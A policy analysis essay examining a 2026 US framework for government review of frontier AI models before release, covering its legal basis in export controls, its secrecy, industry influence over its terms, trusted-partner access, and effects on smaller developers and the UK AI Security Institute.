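These critics disagree about whether licensing would be good. R Street, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for every AI lab whenever someone reports a vulnerability. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects that officials acted after release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Their agreement on the diagnosis is some evidence for it because they want such different things, but they all draw on the same few weeks of events.

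The order's disclaimer is weaker than it looks because it covers only Section 3, while the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic. A developer can therefore reasonably conclude that it had better get approval, even though the White House can truthfully say that the framework doesn't require it.

OpenAI's wording partly supports the critics. The company said that it limited the preview at the government's request, that this should not become the long-term default, and that it complied because this was "the strongest path to broader availability". This suggests OpenAI thought that refusing would delay the release further. But Axios' source also said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, and that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI surely noticed what had happened to Anthropic,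 but it might have agreed to a short delay anyway to stay on good terms with the government writing the rules.

A refusal would be better evidence, but only one has been reported. If Sacks' account is accurate, Anthropic turned down a request and lost both models. None of these critics identifies a developer that declined to join the August framework and suffered for it. They rely on events in June and July, before the agencies had finished the text.

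The exemption for open models, which Dahlkamp and colleagues and others reported in August, narrows the claim further, because a developer could avoid the framework by publishing its model's parameters. Few companies would give away their most valuable product for that reason, but the framework does not act as a licence for those that publish their models anyway. There is good evidence that two leading developers needed official approval in practice during the early summer, but much less evidence of a settled system covering the whole industry. The argument would be much weaker if a developer released a powerful closed model against officials' wishes and kept it on the market, and stronger if there were a second set of export controls.

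### The dispute over legal authority

A president can tell agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them, but cannot create a new duty for private companies to obtain a licence. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that Trump's June order invokes no statute for such a duty, and predicts that courts would quickly have blocked a permit scheme without one. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, which it could not have created anyway. Officials who wanted to stop a release had to find the authority in an existing law.

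They chose the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The regulations cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The bureau can also privately tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter takes effect at once, with no public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but never nearly this broadly.

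Bloomberg published Anthropic's letter on 16 June, and its legal basis was odd. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but covered foreign nationals from every country and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter also cited a broader provision of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision does not settle whether using a model hosted on the developer's own servers is an export.

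Rozenshtein calls a model's trained parameters, or weights, the cleanest fit for export control. Someone who has them can run the model, so sending them abroad looks like an ordinary transfer of technology. A customer in Paris who uses Fable sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, but never receives the weights. Tech Policy Press observes that the law developed around separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas a hosted model is a service that people can use at any time.

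The bureau's past positions also make the theory hard to defend. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and that in 2016 it said potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The government could answer that access would leak some of the technology, because a foreign rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, which is called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it with enough work. If that possibility does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make every conversation with Fable one.

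Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests another route, in which a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop equipment or software for cyberattacks. This is a better argument for controlling dangerous answers than for banning all foreign use, and its strength depends on whether Anthropic's filters work. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay describes the legal fit as strained. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. The members who voted for it presumably doubted that existing law already covered such access.

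Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its platform on Fable, brought the one lawsuit that might have settled the matter. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the directive went beyond the 2018 Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A short shutdown is hard to challenge in court because it can end before a judge rules. The department kept its disputed power and can threaten to use it again.

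### What secrecy adds

If the threshold were published, Lantern's developer could test the model, compare its score with the threshold and plan the release. If officials then objected, the developer could argue that they had misread their own rule. A developer that has never seen the August framework can do neither, and one that has seen it still faces a classified threshold and undefined terms. After the June order, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that they might not know in advance whether a model was covered.

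The firm also expected pressure from outside government, because voluntary frameworks that many companies join tend to become standards of care, the level of caution expected of a responsible business. If a criminal used Lantern to attack a hospital and the hospital sued the developer for negligence, its lawyers might argue that a careful company would have joined the framework. The developer would struggle to answer that argument if it had never been allowed to read the terms.

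Secrecy also prevents companies from learning from one another's cases. Altman did not say what OpenAI had changed before GPT-5.6 went on general sale, so a smaller developer cannot make the same changes in advance. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials treat competitors alike. Commentators could not explain why the Commerce Department singled out Anthropic. Some suspected that the move continued the Pentagon dispute, which allies of the administration denied. Both claims are hard to test without a public standard, which would let people check whether comparable models from other companies also exceeded it.

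Axios reported in late June that Anthropic had asked for a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", which would go further than a written framework. The August framework may have given developers more predictability in private, but it gave the public none. As of 13 October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It was also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer planning to give the British institute access to a model before launch, as Anthropic did with Fable, would need to know this before its next release.

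## How private meetings shape what a standard says

A developer that cannot easily refuse to join a framework has a strong reason to influence its terms. Officials should expect this, but they also need developers to tell them which tests are feasible. The danger is regulatory capture, in which regulation shifts towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve corruption. An official who talks only to developers for two months may come to see the problem as they do.

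Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how capture might happen in American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials take up, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academics, nine mentioned the management of information, seven mentioned the industry's social status, and seven mentioned its influence on the media. The experts worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others.

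These figures count how many experts named a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. Agenda-setting may lead the list partly because outsiders can see it more easily than control of information. News reports have a similar bias because journalists seldom get into closed meetings. This limits the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, which describes 27 patterns of corporate capture that researchers identified in news articles. Older studies of banking and transport rules provide better evidence because the researchers had records.

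### Who gets invited

The people officials invite largely determine which problems the officials hear about. If they invite only developers of frontier models, they will learn a lot about what it costs to delay a release and much less about what it costs a hospital to repair its software after an attack.

Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, counted who met American regulators about the Volcker Rule, the part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 that restricts banks' trading for their own profit and their investment in hedge funds and private equity funds. Congress left the agencies to define important terms in the rule. Five of the agencies voluntarily published logs of their meetings. Krawiec used them to examine the fifteen months between the signing of the Act and the publication of a proposed rule, a period that outsiders can rarely see.

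| Who met the agencies | Logged contacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Financial institutions | 351 | 78.0% |
| Law firms representing them | 35 | 7.8% |
| Industry trade associations, lobbyists and advisers | 33 | 7.3% |
| Public interest, labour, research and advocacy groups | 19 | 4.2% |
| Two senators who sponsored the rule, Paul Volcker, and their staff | 12 | 2.7% |

The financial industry accounted for 93.1% of the contacts. JPMorgan Chase had 27, nearly as many as the 31 for everyone outside the industry. But the table counts each organisation at a meeting as a separate contact, so one April 2011 meeting between the Securities and Exchange Commission and 27 financial firms added 27 contacts. This method also inflates the figures for public interest and labour groups, since four of their five contacts with the commission took place at one meeting.

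The public could also comment, and regulators received about 8,000 letters. Of these, 7,316 were copies or near-copies of one form letter that public interest groups had circulated. Individuals wrote another 515 in their own words. These averaged 86 words, while letters from industry trade groups averaged 4,027. Krawiec found that the individuals' letters were angry and offered regulators almost no help with the rule's technical terms. Public interest, labour and research groups sent more detailed letters, averaging 3,465 words, close to the 3,852 of the financial institutions, but they sent only 14. Few organisations opposing the banks had the staff to write such detailed comments.

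Krawiec measured attempts to influence the rule, and the study ends before the final version, so it can't show whether JPMorgan's 27 meetings with regulators changed anything. It does give reason to doubt the common assumption that rival companies will check one another's influence. Hedge funds competed with the banks' trading desks and might have supported strict limits on them, but they mostly asked for a narrow rule because they wanted to keep the banks as investors.

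There is no meeting log for the August framework. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the public has "no visibility" into who is shaping it. Press accounts of 4 August name only companies, which suggests that officials missed a good deal of evidence that other groups could have supplied. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

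Citation counts are a weak measure of quality, and developers are worth inviting because their most valuable knowledge may never have been published. Tran and colleagues' findings are a reason to include other people as well, since participants in a meeting of companies are likely to hear less of the published research.

### Who knows how the models work

Developers bring test results and experience to a consultation, and officials use them to decide what makes a good test. This works badly when officials cannot check what developers tell them.

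Suppose officials ask the developer of Lantern, the imaginary hacking model, how long each of the 100 tasks should last. In the developer's own trials, Lantern solved 64 tasks with an hour for each and 25 with ten minutes. The developer recommends ten minutes, explaining that shorter tests cost less and let officials examine more models. Both reasons are true, but officials who never see the one-hour result may adopt a test on which Lantern looks fairly harmless.

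*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the people who have it, who in AI are mostly at dominant companies with an interest in the answer. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) writes that the government has classified intelligence, secure computers and knowledge of weapons, but lacks the access to models, up-to-date methods and developers' talent that a good evaluation also needs. Khan adds that the government could acquire these things. Designing the tests jointly with industry is therefore a choice to close the gap quickly.

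In the meantime, a CAISI tester who has worked on earlier evaluations might well ask Lantern's developer for the longer run. A rival developer in the room might also object to the ten-minute limit, unless the limit also suited its own model.

### Before anyone writes a draft

A company that persuades officials to leave a subject out of a draft never has to argue about the wording. Persuading them at this stage may also be easier, because officials who have not yet committed to a text can change course without admitting a mistake.

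In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2012) tested whether ex parte conversations, meaning those off the public record, make a difference at this stage. The study covered 19 rules from seven American transport agencies. For each rule, the agency published a notice asking the public questions before it proposed anything. Yackee's team sampled 230 people and organisations that had answered in writing, and 133 of them agreed to a telephone survey. Of the 126 who answered the question about private contact, 49 had talked to officials outside the written process.

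The researchers then compared each early notice with the proposed rule, or with the notice withdrawing it. They recorded whether the agency had moved towards more regulation or less, and whether each respondent had wanted that change. Respondents without private contact had an estimated 58% chance of getting the shift they wanted, compared with 82% for those with it. The sample is small, so the estimates are imprecise, with 90% confidence intervals of 46 to 71% and 72 to 90%. The estimated advantage from private contact was 41 percentage points for rules that agencies eventually withdrew and 18 for rules they completed. But the study included only seven withdrawn rules, and Yackee treats that comparison as suggestive.

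State and federal government bodies made up 39% of the participants in these private conversations, while businesses and other non-government groups each made up 31%. Businesses rated their own contacts as the least influential, at 1.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.8 for government bodies, though businesses may have understated their influence. If the ratings are accurate, private access seems to help whoever has it. That makes Krawiec's count more worrying, because nearly all the access in banking belonged to one industry.

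The study has two main weaknesses. Officials may have called people whose views they already shared, in which case the conversations didn't cause the agreement. The measure of success is also crude. A trucking company that wanted less regulation counts as successful if the agency regulated less for any reason, and 68 of the 91 successes were of this kind.

The largest AI developers had early access through the White House briefings that preceded the June order. Some also set out their agendas in public. On the day the order was signed, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its plan for federal legislation. The plan defines the main goal of a safety framework as reducing the most severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological and other mass-casualty weapons, loss of human control, and AI that speeds up its own development.

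Khan calls this narrowing of "safety" the most consequential framing choice in the document. It leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, the harms that prompted most AI regulation and that companies must spend money every day to prevent. Khan also considers the choice defensible, because the listed risks are the ones that could cause a catastrophe. The June order is narrower still, because its threshold is purely cyber.

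Companies sometimes ask for stricter rules than the government has set. OpenAI's plan would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory for the most capable models, which the order expressly avoids. But CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a much stricter system, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

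This disagreement matters because earlier research that Krawiec cites found that lobbying before a rule is proposed measurably affects the final rule when the interest groups largely agree. If AI follows this pattern, developers would have had the most influence over terms they all want, such as strict protection for the models they hand over, and less over whether officials can stop a release.

### Definitions and thresholds

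Once a draft exists, a few words can determine whether a framework covers a model. The model Lantern solves 64 tasks without its safeguards but only 10 with them. If the framework's threshold is 60 tasks, adding the words "as deployed" to its definition of capability would exclude Lantern, because the model would then be measured with its safeguards on.

OpenAI's plan reasonably uses this phrase in a rule for federal purchasing. Under that rule, agencies would use only frontier systems that have had a recognised safety evaluation, and evaluators would test those systems as deployed. An agency buying Lantern will use it with its safeguards, so evaluators should test it with them. For evaluations before public release, OpenAI wants CAISI to look at capabilities as well. But if a drafter copied the phrase from the purchasing rule into the definition of a covered frontier model, Lantern would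 be exempt, and someone who read only a summary of the framework would probably not notice.

Undefined terms also matter, because someone must interpret them later. Khan observes that several of OpenAI's proposed duties depend on "severe risk", which the plan never defines, and that CAISI would develop some of the missing measurements with the companies it measures. Khan argues that a body that keeps updating its own standards is continuously open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. The August framework reportedly leaves terms undefined too, which could give developers more chances to influence its meaning, probably also in private.

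A threshold can favour some companies over others. Khan compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as its models become good enough to compete. A large developer might therefore welcome costly requirements that it can afford and a newcomer can't. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* disputes that this strategy is common, arguing that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. It adds that schools, lawyers, media companies and other groups threatened by AI might also try to sway a central regulator. That is a good reason not to treat industry as the only interested party, but it does little to ease concern about the August framework, because the accounts of the meeting mention none of those groups.

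Developers can say how many tasks Lantern solves, but their expertise doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw this distinction from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. He also proposed a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which anyone could read and dispute. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have since taken over decisions about acceptable risk, especially for military systems.

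That argument needs some adjustment for the August framework, because the government has formally kept the decision by having the NSA director set the threshold. But the threshold is classified, so neither the public nor Congress as a whole can debate whether it is too high. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the director worked it out independently or accepted a figure that developers suggested.

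### Advice under contract

Some developers also advise the government as paid contractors. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) made much more about the terms public, drawing on more than 400 pages of heavily redacted documents that the news site had sued to obtain.

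The companies agreed mainly to build prototypes of military AI tools, but all four contracts also provide for an exchange of information. The companies give feedback on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is going. In return, they may receive briefings on military missions and threats, the department's plans for AI, and benchmark datasets for its own uses. A company that knows how a very large customer measures models could prepare its next product accordingly, an advantage that a university researcher without a contract would not have.

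The contracts also schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the developers predict dangers that their own future models might pose. The stated reason is that frontier companies have a clear view of what is coming and can help the Pentagon avoid surprises. This makes some sense, since Lantern's developer knows before anyone else what the next version can do. But the company also hopes to sell that version to the Pentagon, and forecasting a serious danger may delay the sale or lose it.

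Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. Khlaaf said the developers' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had favoured speculative dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. OpenAI replied that its tools support legitimate national security work and that its agreement rules out uses such as mass domestic surveillance. That reply addresses a different criticism, about how the military uses the models. The other three companies did not comment.

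The documents show that the government asked developers to forecast the risks of their own products, under contracts that also pay them to build military tools. They do not include what the companies told officials, or any evidence that the advice reached the August framework. The Pentagon's AI office holds the contracts, but the NSA is responsible for the threshold. Paid advisers also do not always get their way; the Pentagon labelled one of them, Anthropic, a supply chain risk.

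### What happened when Europe opened the door

Inviting everyone to take part might remove any advantage companies gain from private access. The European Union came close to trying this with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but it describes how companies can comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants took part, including academics, developers, safety experts, civil society groups and representatives of member states (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

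Four working groups, each with a chair and vice-chairs, prepared the text. The chairs put out three drafts, on 14 November and 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to a chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Participants had two weeks, until 28 November, to comment on the first, the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That is enough time for a company with a policy department, but very little for a small charity that has to read the whole draft and find a lawyer.

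During the otherwise open consultation, the European Commission also invited model providers to closed workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. Providers already had places in the full assembly, but the Commission gave them this additional access on the grounds that the Code was mainly addressed to them. The workshops informed each round of drafting.

In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that feedback had been extremely helpful and had led to "substantial changes". They repeated this in March in the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which they said had refined the commitments while keeping the Code's objectives. These statements show that feedback mattered, but not whose feedback it was. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From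 Code to Compliance*, explain that it has two tiers, one for all providers of general-purpose models and one on safety and security for models that pose "systemic risk".

In the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but also that "model providers obtained important concessions". The Commission's Henna Virkkunen, in a statement quoted by Verdict, called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Both politicians were urging companies to comply, so they had a reason to stress how much the companies had gained. By 30 July, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to sign, but Meta had refused, so the concessions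 did not satisfy every provider.

The open process did not equalise influence in this case. The companies kept their private workshops, and at least one of the law's own negotiators thought they had won a good deal. But openness probably protected some provisions, because lawmakers and others could read the March draft and press for changes before July. The provisions on rights and copyright might not have survived a negotiation between officials and providers alone. By contrast, Americans who disliked the August framework's exemption for open models learned of it from leaks after officials had finished the text.

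### The case for meeting in small groups

Private meetings can produce better rules. Lantern's developer might know of an unfixed weakness that lets anyone switch off the safeguards. Describing it in a public comment would be reckless, but officials designing a test need to know about it. Private meetings also help when trade secrets are involved, because a company that has to explain its training methods in front of competitors will explain as little as it can.

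Yackee takes this argument seriously, despite finding that private contact benefits those who make it. Regulated companies often have information that officials need to write an accurate, workable rule, and officials can question it in a conversation in a way they can't with a written comment. In Yackee's survey, respondents with private contacts were much more likely than others to have given officials data, scientific studies or proposed wording. Negotiators also tend to posture and refuse to compromise when they have an audience.

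Speed matters too. The EU took eight months to go from first draft to final text, while the American agencies had 60 days. If they had followed the EU's timetable, they would still have been at an early stage when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

These arguments support one-to-one meetings better than group meetings. A developer can be candid about a weakness in a private session with CAISI, but is unlikely to be in a briefing with Meta, Google and Nvidia, which is roughly what the White House arranged on 4 August. A group meeting of competitors was an odd choice if the main concern was protecting trade secrets.

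Early privacy is also easier to defend when a public stage follows. Yackee suggests that some secrecy may be desirable while officials explore ideas, especially because outsiders can catch mistakes in the public comment period that most rules later go through. The August framework had no such period. Lack of time is a weak excuse, since a comment period as short as the EU's first one would have taken 14 of the 60 days. Security concerns don't rule out public drafts either, as NIST has long used them for cryptographic standards.

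### Why nobody can measure the influence on the August framework

Researchers who study lobbying usually compare texts. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 regulations that agencies had sent to the White House budget office for review, during which interest groups can ask for meetings. *Regulatory Lobbying At the Office of Management and Budget*, a conference paper on the same kind of lobbying, describes the method. The researchers use plagiarism software to compare the draft an agency submitted with the final rule in the Federal Register, then check the record of lobbying meetings. With enough rules, they can estimate whether texts change more when lobbyists have met with the office.

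Outsiders have no draft or final text of the August framework and no official record of the meetings. They can compare the June order with anonymous descriptions of the result, as reporters have done. That is enough to raise suspicions, such as that Nvidia's meeting with the president in late July led to the exemption for open models.

Two dated drafts would be a good test of that suspicion. If the exemption was already in a draft from early July, the meeting cannot have caused it, though earlier conversations might have. If it first appeared in the text that officials finished on 1 August, the suspicion would be much stronger but still unproven. Officials might have had their own reasons to exempt open models, such as the difficulty of holding back a model that anyone can already download. Tran and colleagues repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match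 one group's preferences without that group having captured the regulator.

Comparing drafts would also miss some kinds of influence. The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* notes that scholars have traditionally looked for business influence in the differences between proposed and final rules, but that lobbying can also intimidate an agency. Officials who expected a fight over open models might have left them out of the first draft, so no later draft would show their removal. To detect that, a researcher would need the officials' emails and notes from June.

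## Who was left out, and what each group cannot see

Scholars of lobbying can wait for old emails to be released, but other people need the August framework sooner. A hospital's security staff want to know when the next powerful hacking model will arrive, and a start-up wants to know whether its own model faces a review. On the day of the meeting, Axios wrote that companies, policymakers, researchers and American allies outside the process would have to guess how the administration planned to carry out its policy. A British testing institute and one developer's customers have already lost access to models. Most of the other harms that critics describe are still only feared, though some of those fears are reasonable.

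### Security researchers and defenders

Security researchers would first want to know whether the classified benchmark measures what a real attacker could do. Attackers often add scaffolding to a model, software that gives it tools and lets it work through a long job in steps. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a case from late 2025 that Anthropic described. A Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and custom scaffolding to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

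Suppose officials test the imaginary model Lantern without scaffolding, on one program at a time. Its score of 64 out of 100 could badly understate what a skilled group would do with it. A researcher who saw the test design would quickly notice this. Officials may also test each model alone, although some dangers come from several models working together. De Mooy, a policy consultant, makes this point in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

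The NSA's testers may well have thought of both problems, because they know a great deal about real attacks. Outsiders cannot confirm this, so it is reasonable to fear that the benchmark is weak, but that fear is unproven.

An episode from June suggests that outside review would be useful. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research that led to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Stamos works for an AI security company, and one expert's reading does not settle the question. But his finding agrees with Anthropic's own test and comes from someone outside Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check a result under the August framework this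 way without seeing the test.

Defenders, such as the people who maintain a hospital's software, want to know roughly when attackers will have a model like Lantern and which kinds of flaws it finds, so they can fix those first. Defenders who are not among the trusted partners may learn of the model only when it goes on sale, by which time officials may have had it for two months. None of the critics cites a break-in that an earlier warning would have prevented.

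### The trusted-partner list

Some defenders get a model early. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have access and notes that nobody has published the criteria for joining them. The number probably varies by model, since OpenAI's June preview of GPT-5.6 went to only about 20 companies.

Developers used to choose these partners themselves. Anthropic did so for Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. In July two people told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies could have the newest models, though a White House official denied that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Leicht writes in *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, that officials stopped Anthropic from widening Project Glasswing. If that is right, the government has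 at least a veto over some partners.

To see the value of a month's early access, suppose two banks each wrote their own payment software, with similar flaws, and each needs three weeks with Lantern to find and fix them. The first bank, a trusted partner, gets Lantern on 1 October and finishes on 22 October. The second gets it on 1 November, along with everyone else, and finishes on 22 November. From 1 to 22 November, criminals can use Lantern against the second bank but not, or not as easily, against the first.

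The second bank would be safer if both banks used the same supplier's software and the first reported what it found. It is unclear whether the framework requires partners to report their findings. In July, the White House launched a clearinghouse with the private sector to deal with software vulnerabilities, and the clearinghouse might pass such findings on.

Partners may also gain commercially, since a software company with a month's head start can have a product ready on launch day. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

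RUSI objects to the label "trusted partner." Hurel argues that it can work as a political designation in place of a technical one. Unlike a technical description, the label does not specify whether a partner gets Lantern with its safeguards on or off, for how long or for what purpose.

A secret list would also be easy to abuse. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of officials granting the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. The little that is known about actual partners suggests that they were not chosen for partisan reasons. O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that when Anthropic restored Mythos 5 in June, it went to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers".

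Selection seems likely to be unfair because officials who choose partners quickly and privately tend to choose organisations they already know, and they are more likely to know a large bank with a Washington office than a rural hospital. De Mooy expects that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for a place. If officials published their criteria, a hospital could at least apply and, if rejected, ask why.

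### Smaller and open-weight developers

Officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the August talks, according to a Semafor report cited in The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. Nvidia did attend, however. Schwartz and Palazzolo report in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that Reflection AI, a start-up that also works on open models, had joined OpenAI and Anthropic at a briefing on the planned executive order.

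A small developer cannot tell from public information whether the framework covers its next model or, if not, whether it may submit the model anyway. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. According to Nolan, even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model or what that would mean in practice.

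This uncertainty is itself a disadvantage. If the framework requires high-security storage and detailed access logs, a developer that knew this in August could build them into its next project, while one that finds out shortly before launch may have to delay. The Next Web describes review more generally as a compliance cost that is easier to bear when the terms are known in advance.

Nolan reports that people disagree about whether exclusion helps or hurts the developers of open models. Some think these companies can catch up with the leaders more easily because they face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others think customers will drift towards closed models that seem to have the government's approval. RUSI lends some support to the second view, arguing that giving the government early access can help a developer win public contracts and keep competitors out. De Mooy adds that the government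 could let companies advertise that a model had completed its review.

Both effects could occur together. An open-weight developer might release its model a month sooner and then lose a sale to a bank whose lawyers prefer a reviewed product. The lack of implied approval would probably matter most to cautious buyers like the bank and very little to a programmer who downloads models for free. Nolan describes worries but no actual lost sales, and it is too early to tell which effect is larger. Open-weight developers also cannot rely on the exemption lasting, since officials were reportedly considering whether to end it.

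The exemption leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared recent open models with closed ones on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

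If Lantern went on sale on 1 November and the gap stayed the same, an open model with similar skills could appear between the following March and June. Anyone could download it, and Leicht points out that users can simply train such safeguards out of an open model.

Ending the exemption would not do much about this. A Chinese company has little reason to join a voluntary American framework, so the change would mainly affect American developers such as Nvidia. Officials can download a Chinese model and test it without permission, but by then criminals can download it too. The results of testing closed models may be more useful. A high score for Lantern in October is a warning about what open models may do by spring. Several months is enough time for many organisations to prepare, but they would have to know the score, and the framework apparently gives them no way to find out.

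### Foreign governments

An allied testing institute needs access to the model itself, preferably before release and with its safeguards reduced. A regulator needs to know how the Americans tested a model and what they found; otherwise it has to repeat the work. Both need to know whether the framework limits what developers may share with them.

Britain learned in September that its access to unreleased models depended on Washington. Leading developers had voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test models before release, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). This was reportedly the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026). Anthropic said the model was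 available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the government to include more domestic and international partners.

Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

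A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and the developers were "American companies". The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when the British institute helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards before launch. Perhaps the policy then was only that American testers should go first, or perhaps it was newer than the official implied.

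*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Once a model is on general sale, the institute can test it as any customer can, but only with the safeguards on.

The June order may explain the request, since it lets the American government have a model before "other trusted partners" get it. If officials count the British institute as one of those partners, it would get the model after the American government. That need not be a serious problem if the developer leaves a month between the American test and the public launch, but with no gap the institute would get the model on the same day as the public.

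According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Two days later Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the open questions about the framework. The two accounts are compatible because officials can withdraw a request without revealing what the framework contains. Britain's loss of early access to Mythos 5.1 is documented, but lasting exclusion is still only a fear, since officials could make the request again.

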